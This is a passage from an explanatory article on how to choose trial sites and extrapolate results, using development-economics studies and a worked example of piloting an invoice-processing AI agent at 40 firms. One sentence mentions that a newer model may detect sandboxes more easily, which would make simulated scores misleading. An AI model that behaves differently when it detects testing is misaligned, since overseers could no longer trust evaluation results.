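Gechter and colleagues also simulated a naive policymaker who averages the trial results and then offers the training everywhere or nowhere. This policymaker did worst when the trials took place where the model predicted the largest effects. With fewer than three such trials in Bangladesh, the result was worse than running no new trials and relying on the original one. The naive policymaker also did poorly with random sites, and a single random site brought almost no gain because it was likely to be unrepresentative. A careful policymaker who knew that the sites were unusual and updated each corridor's forecast accordingly lost much less.

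These comparisons need some caution. The researchers judged every strategy with the same model they had used to choose the best sites, so choosing those sites was bound to win. The gains are predictions, because the researchers had not yet run the new trials. They also paired random sites only with the naive policymaker, so the comparisons don't show how well random sites would do with careful forecasts for each corridor. In another summary of the work, Gechter and colleagues stress that the harm from unrepresentative evidence depends on how people extrapolate from it.

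### Simpler rules

Few developers have such a detailed theory of their customers, but other rules for choosing sites need only a list of sites and their characteristics. Suppose a developer can test an invoice agent at five of 40 firms, of which 24 have tidy records and 16 have untidy ones.

Stratified random sampling sorts the firms into groups and draws from each in proportion to its size, here three tidy firms and two untidy ones. A simple lottery would include no untidy firms about 6% of the time. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) summarises the guarantee for the statistician Elizabeth Tipton's version of the method. The estimate of the average effect is unbiased if the effect depends only on the characteristics that define the groups. Otherwise, the variation within groups limits the bias. Because the draw is random, unrecorded characteristics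 also balance out on average, although with five firms any one draw can be lopsided.

A different approach is to cover the range of characteristics. Synthetic purposive sampling, developed by Egami and Lee, selects a few sites whose weighted averages come close to each of the sites left out. A firm with 2,000 invoices a month and one with 8,000, weighted equally, might stand in for a firm with 5,000. This works if the effect changes smoothly with size, but not if the agent fails mainly at mid-sized firms because of the software they use. The method can pick outliers, so its standard version penalises them. Another rule minimises the total distance from each firm to the nearest tested firm, which favours typical members of each cluster.

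Dehejia and colleagues checked where a single test would be most informative by using each country and year in their census data to predict the others. They measured how different two places were by the Mahalanobis distance, which puts all characteristics on a common scale and avoids double-counting related ones such as income and schooling. The place with the smallest average distance to the rest gave the best predictions, so the researchers recommend running a single test at the most typical site. Geographical distance was a poor guide to accuracy, and for the effect on family size it had no clear relation to the error up to about 10,000 kilometres.

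When evidence already exists and the aim is to learn how effects vary, they instead recommend adding the site most unlike those already studied, because existing results are least reliable there. However, when they added a second site to the first, a typical site again reduced the average error most.

A developer may also know how its future customers will differ from the firms on its list. Bouyamourn chooses sites to minimise the worst error that such a shift could cause, and the researcher sets a limit on the size of the shift. If the developer expects a larger share of its customers to have untidy records, it could count each untidy firm on the list twice. The share of untidy firms would then rise from 40% to 57%, and the developer might test three of them instead of two.

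In simulations based on a school experiment in Tennessee and a microcredit trial in Morocco, this method had less bias and a smaller worst-case error than existing ones. However, the simulated shifts were of the kind the researcher had specified in advance. A developer who prepares for untidy records does not get this protection if the real problem is old software.

Elaborate methods for choosing sites can also do worse than choosing them at random. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AExGym*, a collection of test problems for experimental designs, used Meager's microcredit data to test whether results at a few sites could predict the sign of the effect elsewhere. They compared random sites with a D-optimal design, which picks the sites that would most precisely estimate a linear relation between site characteristics and effects. Predictions from random sites were better and kept improving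 as sites were added, while those from the D-optimal design stopped improving. A likely reason is that D-optimal designs favour sites with extreme characteristics, which are most useful if the relation really is linear.

That result comes from one data set and a comparison with one rival method. In another of their tests, which sought the group in a US health survey with the largest effect, methods that learned from earlier results beat an even spread. The first result does not contradict the poor performance of random corridors in South Asia, where the policymaker had only a few sites and applied one answer to a whole country.

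### Very small pilots

A first pilot often serves only to decide whether a larger study is worthwhile. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, show that a representative sample can be the wrong choice for that purpose. In their model, a treatment goes on to a larger trial only if the pilot's result is statistically significant, and people adopt it only if the larger trial succeeds too.

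Suppose an agent improves results by 0.4 standard deviations at tidy firms and not at all at untidy ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average effect is 0.2. A small pilot with a standard error of 0.2 has a 64% chance of a significant result if it includes only tidy firms, but only a 26% chance with an even mix, so a representative pilot would probably lead people to end the project by mistake.

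The advantage disappears with a budget large enough to reduce the standard error to 0.05, because the mixed pilot then succeeds 99% of the time. If the agent does serious harm at untidy firms, so that the average effect is −0.1, the mixed pilot almost never passes, while the pilot at tidy firms always does.

The best single group for a small pilot depends on its expected effect, how well it predicts results elsewhere and how much it costs to recruit. Li and colleagues also consider what a researcher should do if other people insist on a significance test before adoption, though they do not recommend requiring one. With a small enough budget, a single group is still the best choice even if adoption depends on the pilot alone, but it may be a different group. If a large, representative trial comes later, it filters out false successes, so the pilot can use a group with a large expected effect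 even if that group predicts results at other firms less well. A company that goes straight from its first pilot to a wide release should give more weight to how well the group predicts results elsewhere.

### Using a few trials to correct a cheaper estimate

Randomised trials at a few sites can also show how far to trust a cheaper method that can be used everywhere. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 37 randomised trials of American training and employment programmes. For each trial, it also estimated the effect without using the control group. Instead, a machine-learning model used the tax records of similar people who had not enrolled to predict what the trainees would have earned without the programme.

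These estimates can be biased, because people who sign up for training may be more motivated than others with the same work history. Chetty and colleagues did not assume this bias away but measured it. The typical difference between the two kinds of estimate was $2,333 in annual earnings. Some of that was chance, with a typical error of $1,366 in the trials' control groups and $795 in the predictions. Removing both leaves the bias:

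√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717

Including the remaining chance error, the cheap estimates were typically off by $2,073, about the same as the trials themselves ($2,126). An older method that used less data had a bias of $4,485.

The cheap method could then estimate effects for years and cities without trials. The Year Up United programme raised annual earnings by $9,627 in a trial that enrolled people in 2013 and 2014. By the new method, its estimated effect two years after enrolment grew from $5,198 for people who joined in 2007 to $12,000 for those who joined in 2017, then fell to $9,077 for those who joined in 2022. The estimated effect more than tripled in one city between 2007 and 2022, while in another it stayed near $6,800.

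Effects also varied widely within the trial, with a standard deviation of about $7,000 across its nine sites. For a site one standard deviation above average, the trial's overall result would be off by about $7,050, more than three times the typical error of the local estimate. At Opower's first sites, however, results from trials elsewhere were more accurate than non-randomised local comparisons, because savings varied little between sites and the local comparisons were heavily biased.

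The method assumes that the bias at a new site comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials, which is plausible only for similar programmes that enrol people in similar ways. The bias varied even among the 37, and the estimate falls to zero without the trials of welfare-to-work and subsidised-job programmes. Chetty and colleagues also cite a study of Facebook advertising in which comparable methods had a large bias, because the researchers could not see the bidding data that determined who saw the adverts. Raj Chetty leads an organisation that uses the method to invest in training programmes.

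Developers could treat sandbox scores in the same way. Suppose they run an agent in a sandbox and in live use at ten firms. The sandbox overstates the live success rate by 8 points on average, and this error has a standard deviation of 6 points across firms. If the sandbox score for an eleventh firm is 85%, the corrected forecast is 77%, with a 95% range from about 63% to 91%. That range is wide, but it reflects the uncertainty in the forecast, which developers could not estimate from the sandbox alone.

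To do this well, developers would need many firms, since 10,000 tasks at one firm still measure the error at only one firm. The firms should resemble future customers, and the agent should have the same model, tools and permissions in both settings. People would also have to grade live and simulated work by the same standard. The mix of tasks matters too, because tests with simulated customers understated success on some tasks and overstated it on others. A new model may change the error again, especially if it detects sandboxes more easily, so developers would have to keep collecting paired live and simulated results. Even a perfect correction would give only the agent's success rate, not a treatment effect.

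### Knowing why something works

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that statistical evidence of this kind cannot replace knowledge of why a treatment works. In a passage quoted in *Validity*, an online chapter on trial design, they point out that proving a treatment worked in one place does not by itself guarantee it will work in another. They also object to treating external validity as a yes-or-no question, because a result can be useful even if it does not hold elsewhere.

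Suppose an agent fails at a firm because its payment tool rejects invoices with an empty tax field. A developer who knows this can predict failures at any firm that leaves the field empty, even one unlike those tested. If the developer knew only that the agent did worse at small firms, they might wrongly advise a small firm that fills in every field against using the agent.

Gechter and colleagues accept much of this argument. They define external validity by how informative a result is about other places, and their theory explains why distance matters, so a result from a short corridor can help predict the effect in a long one. But theories can be wrong and can make people overconfident, so the researchers combined theirs with a part of the model based on similarity. For the corridor between Dhaka and the coastal district of Noakhali, the theory alone implied almost no chance that training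 would do harm, while harm was a real possibility under the similarity-based part.

Comparing sites can also help explain why something works. Chetty and colleagues found larger gains in programmes that placed trainees in well-paid jobs in the industry they had trained for. Within one programme, Year Up United, effects were also larger in the places and years where it placed more people in such jobs. This is a correlation, but the next trial could test whether these placements cause the larger gains.

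Sometimes nobody finds the explanation in time. Most of the decline in Opower's savings remained unexplained even with data from 111 trials, but a large random sample of utilities would still have given a good national forecast. The objection is strongest when there are few sites, as in most agent pilots. Agent developers have an advantage over economists because they can often recreate a failure in a sandbox and change one thing at a time until they find the cause.

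### Five pilot firms out of 40

Suppose a company owns the 40 firms in the invoice example and wants to decide which should use the agent. It can order any of them to take part in a test, so it does not need volunteers. The agent is worth its cost at a firm if it raises the share of invoices that staff close correctly by more than 3 percentage points.

The company first records the characteristics most likely to matter, in this case the state of each firm's records and the age of its accounting software. It then sorts the firms into four groups and picks pilot firms at random from each. The group with untidy records and old software gets two places, because the company expects to buy more firms of that kind and is least sure about them. If a chosen firm cannot take part, the company draws another from the same group and notes the reason.

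At each pilot firm, a lottery assigns 1,000 invoices to the agent and 1,000 to clerks working without it. The vendor provides only the support that all 40 firms would later get. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Records | Software | Firms | Pilot firms | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | New | 16 | 1 | +8 |
| Tidy | Old | 8 | 1 | +5 |
| Untidy | New | 8 | 1 | +4 |
| Untidy | Old | 8 | 2 | −2 and +2 |

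The simple average of the five results is 3.4 points, but it gives too much weight to the last group. Weighting each group by its number of firms gives 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 points. Subtracting the 3 points that cover the cost would leave an average gain of 2 points per firm from adopting the agent everywhere. Leaving out the eight firms with untidy records and old software would raise this to 2.6.

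Forecasts for individual firms are much less certain. If effects within a group have a standard deviation of 4 points, a forecast based on one pilot firm has a margin of error of about 12 points. Testing ten times as many invoices at the same firm would only reduce it to 11. The company should therefore process a small group of invoices without the agent at each new firm, and use partial pooling to combine the firm's results with those from the pilots.

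The company can also run the agent in a sandbox on invoices from the five firms and write down its forecasts before the pilots begin. Comparing the forecasts with the pilot results could expose a large error, such as a sandbox that overstates success by 30 points everywhere, but five comparisons are too few to support a reliable correction. If the sandbox's errors had a standard deviation of 6 points across the five firms, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 4 to 17 points.

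If there is money for a sixth pilot, it should probably go to a firm with untidy records and new software. That group's only result is 1 point above the threshold, so another test could easily change the decision for its other firms. Another pilot among the 16 firms with tidy records and new software would probably produce a more impressive result but be less likely to change what the company does.
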